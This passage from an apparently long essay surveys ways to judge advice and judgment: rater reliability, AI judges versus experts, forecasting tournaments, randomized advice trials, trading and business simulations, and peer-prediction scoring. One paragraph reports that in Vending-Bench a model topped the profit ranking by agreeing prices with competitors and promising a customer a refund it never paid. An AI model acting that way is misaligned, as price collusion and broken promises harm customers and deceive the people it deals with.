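With r at 0.27 and three raters, this gives 0.81 / 1.54, or about 0.53. With ten raters it gives 2.7 / 3.43, or about 0.79.

| Number of raters | Overall quality (r = 0.27) | Boundaries or clinical accuracy (r = 0.087) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A panel of three, as in the psychiatric and diabetes studies, is therefore too small to rank similar answers with much confidence. Ten raters would give a reasonably reliable score for overall quality, but even 25 would give only a moderately reliable one for clinical accuracy.

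The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. An expert's score can be thought of as

score = quality + shared bias + individual error

Averaging the experts' scores reduces their individual errors, which partly cancel out, but not the bias they share, which is the same in every score.

Suppose one answer is better by 0.2 points, but every rater unconsciously adds half a point to the other because it is longer. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one point, a single rater will score the worse answer higher 58% of the time. Adding raters makes this mistake more likely, because averaging reduces their individual errors but not the bias they share. The average of ten raters will favour the worse answer 75% of the time, and the average of 100 raters 98% of the time.

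AI judges can give stable scores that miss what experts see. Kiuchi and colleagues had four AI systems score each counselling session three times. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the sessions an average of 4.88 out of 5 for overall quality, while the human experts gave them about 2.95. All four systems scored overall quality at least 1.17 points above the panel, and averaging more runs of the same system wouldn't close that gap. In their explanations, the AI judges often praised respectful wording, tidy structure and rapid planning where the experts had complained of shallow responses to the client's emotions. The experts could also share a bias, and comparing two sets of opinions can't show which is closer to the truth.

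### Whether well-rated reasoning is right

Researchers can test experts' ratings against the truth when the experts have rated written reasoning that led to a checkable conclusion. Forecasters in the ACE tournament often explained their probabilities in writing. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of those explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness, according to a checklist from the project's training. The raters knew the subject, since they had made forecasts on the same questions. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 of these explanations, each with about 11 ratings.

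They compared the ratings with an automatic score. GPT-4o, a language model, marked each of 60 patterns of reasoning as absent, partly present or clearly present in each explanation. The patterns included the use of statistics from past cases, reliance on gut feeling, and confirmation bias, defined here as citing evidence for only one outcome. A statistical procedure then combined the marks into one score, weighting each pattern by how well it had predicted accuracy in earlier seasons.

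The researchers measured a single forecast's accuracy as the difference between its Brier score and those of other recent forecasts on the same question. They also averaged the ratings and scores for each forecaster with at least ten rated explanations, and compared these averages with the forecaster's accuracy over the season. They later repeated both tests on explanations from a separate experiment on teamwork.

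The table gives the correlations with accuracy. The percentages show roughly how often the better-rated of two forecasts or forecasters would be more accurate if ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves.

| Comparison | Human ratings | Score from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, ACE | 0.07 (52%) | 0.23 (57%) |
| Forecasters, ACE | 0.40 (63%) | 0.50 (67%) |
| Single forecasts, teamwork experiment | 0.19 (56%) | 0.16 (55%) |
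| Forecasters, teamwork experiment | 0.33 (61%) | 0.46 (65%) |

On single forecasts in ACE, the human ratings predicted accuracy barely better than chance. Luck accounts for some of this, since even a forecaster's record from the previous season correlated only 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Averaging over at least ten forecasts reduces the effect of luck, and the correlation between ratings and accuracy rises to 0.40. An organiser will learn very little about contestants' judgment from one essay each, but may learn a fair amount from ten or more.

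Disagreement between raters explains little of the weak result. Among raters who had scored many of the same explanations, two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.33, so the average of 11 ratings has a reliability of about 0.84 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The panel's opinion of each explanation was fairly stable but had little to do with whether the forecast was good.

Ratings correlated strongly with length (0.62, using the square root of the word count so that extra words count for less in long texts), but length barely correlated with accuracy (−0.03). Raters also strongly favoured explanations full of facts. These tended to accompany better forecasts, but raters gave them more credit than the connection justified. Raters hardly penalised extreme confidence, although it was the most important warning sign of a poor forecast once Karvetski and colleagues had controlled for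 the other patterns. Otherwise the raters' instincts were mostly sound. They disliked vague generalities, oversimplification and gut feeling, all of which accompanied less accurate forecasts.

The gap between 0.07 and 0.23 exaggerates the language model's advantage as a reader. GPT-4o was given each forecaster's probability as well as the explanation. The human raters saw only the explanation, so they could not check whether the probability fitted the reasoning, which was one of the best predictors of accuracy. The procedure's weights had also been fitted to earlier forecasts with known results, while the human raters applied a checklist. When the scores are compared across forecasters, the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 could be chance, since only 141 people had enough rated explanations.

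The ratings were more useful for identifying bad reasoning than for choosing between good explanations. Within the worst-rated third of ACE explanations, higher ratings were associated with more accurate forecasts, but there was no detectable relationship within the middle or top third. The language model's score was also most informative near the bottom. A panel like this could sensibly eliminate the weakest entries in a contest, but its choice of winner would be weak evidence of who had the best judgment.

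In the teamwork experiment, human ratings did better than the language model's score on single forecasts, by 0.19 to 0.16, and also separated better forecasts from worse ones within the top and middle thirds. This test was much larger, with 42,809 explanations, and its questions were about events after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the answers. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was for revising their own forecasts. That may be a better question than whether an explanation follows a checklist, because it makes the rater think about what is likely to happen. But the forecasters, topics and type of forecast also differed, so the change of question may not be the reason. Length was the strongest single predictor of ratings here, with a correlation of 0.53.

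### Advice on moral dilemmas

Most advice can't be scored against outcomes the way forecasts can with a Brier score. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. GPT-4 answered 20 dilemmas from the column in Appiah's style and at about the same length. Matching the style and length removed much of the advantage that a wordier or friendlier answer might have had.

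Raters who didn't know the source chose the more useful of the two answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) give the final results in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

| Raters | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Paid online participants | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Experts (academics and clergy) | 55.5% |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The result for the experts rests on 110 choices by 11 people. The margin of error for GPT-4's share of those choices runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might prefer Appiah by two to one or GPT-4 by three to one. Another six experts scored answers separately on a seven-point scale, and gave Appiah an average of 4.94 and GPT-4 4.92. These results are consistent with a tie, but they are too imprecise to establish one or to show that experts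 and laypeople have different tastes.

The researchers measured perceived usefulness because, they argue, most moral dilemmas have no single best solution, so the natural judge is the person who has the problem. The column's letters are anonymous, so the raters had to imagine being the letter writer, and none of them had to live with the advice.

One letter came from a man who had hidden from his spouse of ten years that a trust fund paid him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 encouraged him to tell the truth and assured him that his partner's love was "based on who you are as a person". That is kind and may well be true, but GPT-4 had no way to verify it. The man had spent years assuring his spouse that his income was secure, and the couple lived comfortably. A rater who imagines being the man may find the assurance comforting, but whether it was wise to rely on it depends on how the spouse reacts.

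It is also unclear what makes someone an expert on such questions. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, mostly through their own networks, and concede that the selection was somewhat arbitrary. If Nguyen is right that only a good moral judge can recognise another, organisers need good moral judgment to choose the panel. Selecting people by professional title doesn't solve this, since a pastor and a secular philosopher may start from different principles, as the psychiatrists did.

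Terwiesch and Meincke add that average scores penalise controversial advice. A platitude that everyone rates 5 out of 7 beats an answer that half the panel rates 7 and half rates 1, though a person who receives both answers can ignore the bad one. An organiser who reports only averages tends to reward advisers who offend nobody, much as B won in the earlier example of the blunt, tactful and flattering advisers.

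Hiding the source of advice removes one kind of popularity. In a later experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that before anyone had seen the advice, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over an AI. When people read both answers, 53.2% of choices favoured Appiah's if the sources were labelled and 46.3% if they were not. Some of Appiah's support therefore came from his being human or from his reputation.

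Raters also preferred AI advice in other comparisons, and it is similarly unclear what they were recognising. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) reported in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* that 404 survey participants found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited people whose work involves giving advice, including teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches. These raters ranked answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The gap widened when they considered long-term benefit, though they were predicting that benefit from the text.

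The same raters preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where they rated GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. They evidently noticed this difference and still thought GPT-4o's advice was likely to work better. They may have been right, since encouragement can help someone struggling with self-discipline. Kumar and colleagues call these raters experts but acknowledge that the raters may not technically qualify, and giving advice for a living doesn't by itself show that the advice works.

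### The best case for expert comparison

Expert comparison has its longest record in schools, where teachers have used Thurstone's idea to assess essays and other open-ended work. Educational researchers call the method comparative judgment. Teachers pick the better of two pieces of work, and a model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a scale. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (San Verhavert and colleagues, 2019) examined 49 such assessments and found that a piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

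Comparing essays this way takes a lot of reading, but each decision can be quick, and teachers don't need a detailed marking scheme. They can give credit for an original argument that a scheme might not have covered. The method also has a better claim to validity for school essays than for life advice, because teachers want to measure the essay itself and can judge how well a pupil writes without anyone having to follow the essay's recommendations.

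Some of the high reliability figures in this field are misleading. Many systems choose pairs adaptively, matching work that seems close in quality to learn more from each comparison. Tom Bramley showed in *Investigating the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) that this can inflate the reliability statistic, even when simulated judges choose at random. Organisers can avoid the problem by choosing pairs at random or by checking whether two separate groups of judges produce similar rankings.

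Professional work is another good setting. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. They supplied files from the job, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and engineering plans. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a human's work with an AI model's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83%.

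These evaluators have advantages over people who rate advice on a stranger's marriage. An accountant can check the figures in a spreadsheet and knows what a client would accept. They usually judge a final product, so less depends on later events, although a sensible-looking investment plan can still fail. Presentation also affects the result, since OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. Professionals comparing the same pair agreed about 71% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect differences in taste as well as mistakes.

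## Contests and trials scored by what happened

Expert panels and arena voters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. An organiser could instead rank advisers by how people fared after taking their advice. Forecasting competitions already score beliefs against what happened. Scoring decisions this way would also test how well contestants choose between options and act on their choices, which probability forecasts don't measure.

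### How people fared after taking advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. The well-being of those who had discussed a problem was slightly worse than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up.

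People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, and the same was true in the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed something the chatbot suggested. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. Without the hobby group, an organiser would have credited the AI with that improvement. The trial is also limited because participants reported their own behaviour, and one short conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being much.

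In a longer trial, people liked some chatbots more without benefiting more from them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make versions more or less inclined to befriend the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Each of 2,028 UK adults talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants rated the friendlier versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

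Their lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Arena votes mostly come from short conversations with unfamiliar models, so they probably overstate how much people would like a friendly model after a month. The helpfulness ratings matched the health results more closely. This is some reason to ask voters which answer helped them rather than which they preferred, though one trial can't establish that helpfulness ratings predict benefit.

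Ratings can also rise simply because people get used to an adviser. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. They came to find it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it knew anything about them. The trial focused on closeness, reliance and sharing personal information, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationships improved. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred a flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice. After three weeks, people who had used it were less satisfied with their real-life social contact.

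AI advice does sometimes seem to help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 486 American students got either a well-being app with a chatbot or a place on a waiting list. Over six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive emotions, more resilience and less loneliness than those on the waiting list, but no less depression or anxiety. Some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better, which students on the waiting list had no reason to do. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes the app. The hobby conversations were a tougher comparison because they also gave the control group a friendly chatbot.

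### One adviser, opposite results

Revenue and profit are easier to measure than well-being. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly chose 322 to receive a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and gave the rest a business guide. Over the next two months, the groups' average revenues and profits did not differ detectably.

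The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made businesses that started in the weaker half do nearly 10% worse and may have made those in the stronger half do over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

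The weaker owners sent the assistant about as many messages as the stronger ones, asked about similar subjects and got similar suggestions, but they acted on different ones. About 51% of the weaker owners with the assistant later mentioned advertising or cutting prices, compared with 39% of those without it. Both steps cost money and may bring in few customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their particular business. The owner of an internet café, for example, began renting out gaming accessories. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers conclude that the results depended on the owners' own judgment, specifically whether they could tell good AI advice from bad.

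This explanation is plausible, but Otis and colleagues arrived at it by exploring the data afterwards. In a February 2024 draft, they had instead suggested that weaker owners did worse because those owners asked for help with harder tasks.

If the later explanation is right, it weakens one reply to the sceptic, which is that people can recognise good advice about their own lives because they know the particulars. These owners knew their businesses far better than the assistant did, and many still seem to have picked suggestions that hurt them. The trial also shows a difficulty for any tournament that ranks advisers by results, because an adviser's results can depend on whom it advises. The assistant would have looked valuable in a trial of only strong businesses and harmful in a trial of only weak ones.

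### How long luck takes to average out

Trading contests produce results faster than trials of advice. Trading also requires more of a contestant than forecasting does, since a trader has to decide how much to stake on a belief and when to give it up. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 AI models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 days. The models divided their money among 15 US stocks and cash, and also bet on a prediction market. Models with high Arena scores did not trade better, but 50 days is far too short to tell whether this is because voters can't recognise good judgment.

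Suppose a trader's decisions truly add 5% a year, and her results swing around that average by about 20% from year to year. After n years, her average result has a standard error of 20/√n. To rule out chance, statisticians commonly ask for a result at least two standard errors above zero, which here requires

5 = 2 × 20 / √n

so √n is 8 and n is 64 years. The last column of the table compares her with a trader who has no edge but whose results swing just as much, assuming their luck is independent.

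| Years of trading | Standard error of her average | Chance that she is ahead of the other trader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 57% |
| 4 | 10% | 64% |
| 16 | 5% | 76% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 92% |

Even after 64 years, she would fail the test half the time, because her average is as likely to fall below 5% as above it. Checking her account daily wouldn't help, because her daily edge of about 0.02% and typical daily swing of about 1.3% add up to the same 5% and 20% over a year. Over 50 trading days, her edge would add about 1% to her return, but the typical swing would be about 9%. If the models in LiveTradeBench had edges of this size, the contest would probably have shown little connection with Arena scores even if voters had ranked the models perfectly by trading skill.

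The organiser can shorten the wait by removing luck unrelated to the trader's choices. If subtracting the movements of the whole market halved her 20% swing, 16 years would be enough.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) made a similar adjustment. Wang ran six AI models through replays of three periods of the US stock market, including the crash of 2020, for a total of 91 runs. Wang then split each run's return into the part due to market movements and general investment style and the part due to picking stocks. No run had a statistically significant gain from picking stocks. Changing only the random seed, which controls chance in a model's replies, changed the final return by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

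Wang also compared each decision with the same decision about a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. He tested small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models might do better.

A model tested on past events may remember what happened, a problem that live trading doesn't have. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly said whether stocks had risen or fallen over periods in 2022 in 75% of cases. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 53%. Careless timing also creates a false appearance of skill. When Wang matched each headline to the closing price on its date, one simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. But some of those headlines were published after the market closed. When he allowed trades only after publication, the rule lost 0.07% per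 trade.

A trading contest may fail to rank the models it is meant to compare. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that the software built around a model, which organises its memory and its approach to risk, affected results more than the choice of model did.

### Running a business, playing a game

A trader in these contests responds to prices but hardly affects them. Business simulations add decisions whose effects build up over time. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, pays for research and negotiates with clients, and is scored on its final cash. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, and that costs in such simulations mount even if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore has to notice problems that nobody has asked it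 about, unlike a forecaster.

These contests set one target in advance, which simplifies the choice of aims, a central part of practical wisdom. A company scored on its cash on day 500 gets no credit for customers who would have stayed until day 600. In another simulated business, *AhaBench* (2026) measures both final profit and the average of the running total over the year. The second measure favours an agent that makes its money early over one that makes the same amount on the last day. A sensible owner might care about either, and the ranking could depend on which measure the organiser picks.

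A cash score also doesn't reflect how the agent got the money. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which AI agents manage simulated vending machines. Its *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had ranked first with a record profit. The model had also agreed prices with its competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so it was arguably following instructions, but by Aristotle's standard it had shown cleverness rather than wisdom.

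Scoring by results doesn't always remove the influence of persuasiveness either. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and then move their armies at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Meta, 2022) reports that an AI system called Cicero scored more than double the average of its human opponents across 40 online games. A good player has to judge whom to trust and plan several moves ahead, but also has to persuade other players to help, so the final score combines these abilities. A business's profits likewise depend partly on how persuasively it sells.

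### Judging a decision by its result

People may misread the results of even a fair contest. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Students rated the decision higher if they read that the operation had succeeded than if they read that the man had died, although they knew everything relevant that the physician had known.

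Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. Students they asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. In experiments with gambles, participants also thought less of a choice if the rejected option would have paid well. Telling evaluators how the rejected option would have turned out can therefore add to the bias.

It can be reasonable to learn from a bad result. If the man's family didn't know what the physician knew, his death would be some evidence that the physician had overlooked something. The students already had the facts, so the death gave them no such evidence. A tournament that scores hundreds of decisions by a fixed rule is in a better position than the family or the students, because no single result counts for much. The danger returns when the organiser or a newspaper singles out the winner's boldest decision and praises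 it because it worked.

### What the other advice would have done

Suppose one adviser tells the tenant to sue her landlord and another tells her to send one more letter. She sues and recovers three quarters of her deposit. The value of the first adviser's recommendation, compared with the second's, is

what she recovers by suing − what she would have recovered with the letter

The second quantity is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a choice nobody made. The letter might have recovered the whole deposit or none of it. In a forecasting competition, every contestant can be scored against the same event, but the tenant can follow only one course at a time.

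Assigning tenants to advisers at random solves this. The two groups will have similar cases on average, so the difference in their results estimates the difference between the advisers. Comparing each adviser's past clients doesn't work, because tenants with strong cases may prefer the adviser who likes going to court. Even with random assignment, the organiser never learns what the other advice would have done for any one tenant.

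Scoring advisers by outcomes requires many clients. Suppose 60% of one adviser's clients get their deposits back and 55% of the other's do. With N clients each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.70/√N, so the five-point gap reaches two standard errors at roughly 780 clients per adviser. An arena can collect that many votes in an afternoon, but the organiser of this contest needs that many disputes and has to wait for each one to end.

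A megastudy spreads the cost of research by testing many ideas at once. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to 54 four-week programmes, most of them designed to get people to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. Outside judges, including professors of public health and professionals in applied behavioural science, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

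This result counts against using expert panels, at least on this subject. The judges had a hard task because many programmes had similar effects, but an organiser who had asked them to choose a winner would have learned little. The highest of the megastudy's 54 measured effects is probably partly due to luck, as is the best score among a developer's many private entries on Arena, so the organiser should test the top few programmes again. The megastudy's design could also rank AI advisers, with each model advising a random share of the clients.

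Nobody can randomly assign countries to foreign policies, however, and some personal decisions are too serious to decide by coin toss. A simulation avoids both problems because the organiser can return to the moment of decision, change the choice and run it again. IARPA, which had paid for the ACE forecasting tournament, tried this in a later programme, FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Research teams studied histories generated by the strategy game Civilization V and estimated how events would have gone under different conditions. The organisers could check the answers by running the game with those conditions changed, much as the Forecasting Research Institute now does with Freeciv.

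Replays work best when the simulated world responds to what contestants do. Wang's markets followed their recorded prices whatever the agents bought, so more runs showed how erratic the agents were but didn't test them in new markets. A game can generate as many new histories as the organiser has the resources to run. If it includes simulated people whose replies vary, though, the organiser has to average many runs of each choice. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models write the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench, so two runs can differ by chance, while a simulation called YC-Bench uses clients that follow fixed rules and leaves out bargaining with suppliers.

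The designers of a simulation also decide the outcome of each choice. If their simulated landlord always gives in after a third letter, an adviser who recommends persistence will score well, whatever real landlords do.

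## Scoring answers that no event will settle

Some questions have no result that organisers can wait for and no believable simulation they can run. Nobody will observe how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 in 2020 under a national mask mandate, because the country never had one. A forecaster who gives humanity a 1% chance of dying out by 2100 will probably die before the forecast can be scored. Organisers have to score answers to such questions against something else, often other people's answers. This can reward popularity again, a problem that scoring against events had removed.

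### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose that an organiser recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two separate groups. Everyone answers the same question, and each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between her answer and the other group's median. If that median is 30%, she loses four times as much for saying 50% as for saying 40%. She can't see the other group's answers, but she knows its members are good forecasters trying to work out the truth, so her own careful estimate should be her best guide to what they will say.

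The scheme can also reward forecasters who do little work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write the same number, whichever it is, they all win, and none of them gains by changing the answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her. The method therefore relies on forecasters whom the others expect to be conscientious.

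The researchers first tested it on questions that events would settle. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to be rewarded for matching the outcomes, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

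| Basis for prizes | Median error | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Actual outcomes (superforecasters) | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Participants who had to match the superforecasters did about as well as those who had to match reality, and clearly better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, they did slightly worse than the group that had to match reality. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this test was easier than the method itself would be. Ordinary people probably assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, so they had good reason to aim for it. They might have behaved differently if they had been predicting one another.

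In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's forecasts. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, assuming that the policy began at once and nothing else changed. Without that assumption, a forecaster might predict more deaths under a mask mandate because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Together they expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000.

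The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, which could be checked. Their median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Anyone who foresaw the 2021 deaths would probably have lost money by predicting them, because the other team expected far fewer. The ranking of policies could still be right even if the totals were wrong. Later studies agreed that banning gatherings of more than 50 people and tracing contacts did relatively little, but several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters' ranking implied.

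Rewards for matching others also discourage people from using knowledge that few share. In Lehmann's example, two players win if they give a picture the same label, so a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx". Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't move the team's median unless she convinces many teammates.

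Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the Covid tournament, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though typically not very different from them. People may stray further from their beliefs when the game is simple and repeated. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and others on a related method, in which players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Players paid a flat fee were more truthful.

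### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for the largest dangers because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. It recommends also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. Later that year, 169 superforecasters and specialists spent four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimating the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. They could earn money by predicting other participants' views and by persuading them.

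According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when no result will soon prove them wrong.

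The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and feedback that often took more than a week. One commenter noted that about half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A conversation might have worked better. A single online chat with an AI could move people's views on British policy by many points, although those people had not built careers or reputations on the subject.

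The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean that better judges see less danger, but people with typical opinions may also find it easier to predict what others think. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) cites a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would, while those who refused predicted 30%. People use their own opinion as evidence of what others think, which is often reasonable. In the tournament, those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. They would probably have made that mistake whether or not their worry was justified.

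### The surprisingly popular answer

Reciprocal scoring gives a lone expert little reason to reveal what she knows. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use predictions of other people's answers to find out when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Everyone answers a question and predicts how common each answer will be. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most.

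One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people think of Philadelphia because it is large and famous. McCoy told Knowledge at Wharton that 33% of a group of MIT students answered no, although the group had predicted that only 23% would. The correct answer, "no", was therefore surprisingly popular. Students who believed that Philadelphia was the capital expected almost everyone to agree, while those who knew it wasn't expected to be outnumbered. Both sides were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence, as in the experiment with debate judges, would not have overturned the majority.

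Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. The majority says yes in both worlds, so its verdict is uninformative. Suppose also that people know these two rates and start out thinking that both worlds are equally likely. For someone whose own evidence points to yes, the chance that Philadelphia is the capital rises to

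0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

She therefore predicts that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). Someone whose evidence points to no puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%. The table shows the averages.

| Actual world | Share saying yes | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia is not the capital | 60% | 73% | No |
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 77% | Yes |

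Nobody is sure which world is real, so everyone predicts a share between the two rates. The actual share is the rate for the real world, so the correct answer always gets a larger share than people predicted.

The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. In the art test, professionals tended to guess low because expensive works are rare. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work was classed as expensive with only about a quarter of the votes, because few people expected others to vote that way.

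These questions had answers that somebody could have known. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the rule on predictions for 216 American football games and 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections. They also applied it separately to the people who scored highest on a test of subject knowledge.

| Forecasts | Correct by majority | Correct by surprisingly popular rule |
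|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, most knowledgeable | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, most knowledgeable | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The gains among knowledgeable people amount to two or three games and three or four races, which could easily be luck. FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat both methods on both subjects. An earlier football study also gives the rule little support. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, first reported that the rule beat all the alternatives they tried. They later corrected their results, and Rutchick and colleagues say the rule did worse than a simple majority in that study.

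A crowd guessing the result of next Sunday's game may have no special knowledge, like knowing about Harrisburg, for the rule to find. The rule also requires people to have some idea of what others think. If everyone predicts an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority's, as the economist Aurélien Baillon told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. This may help explain why the rule cut errors by only 14% on the general-knowledge questions, where most predictions were close to even, compared with 48% on state capitals.

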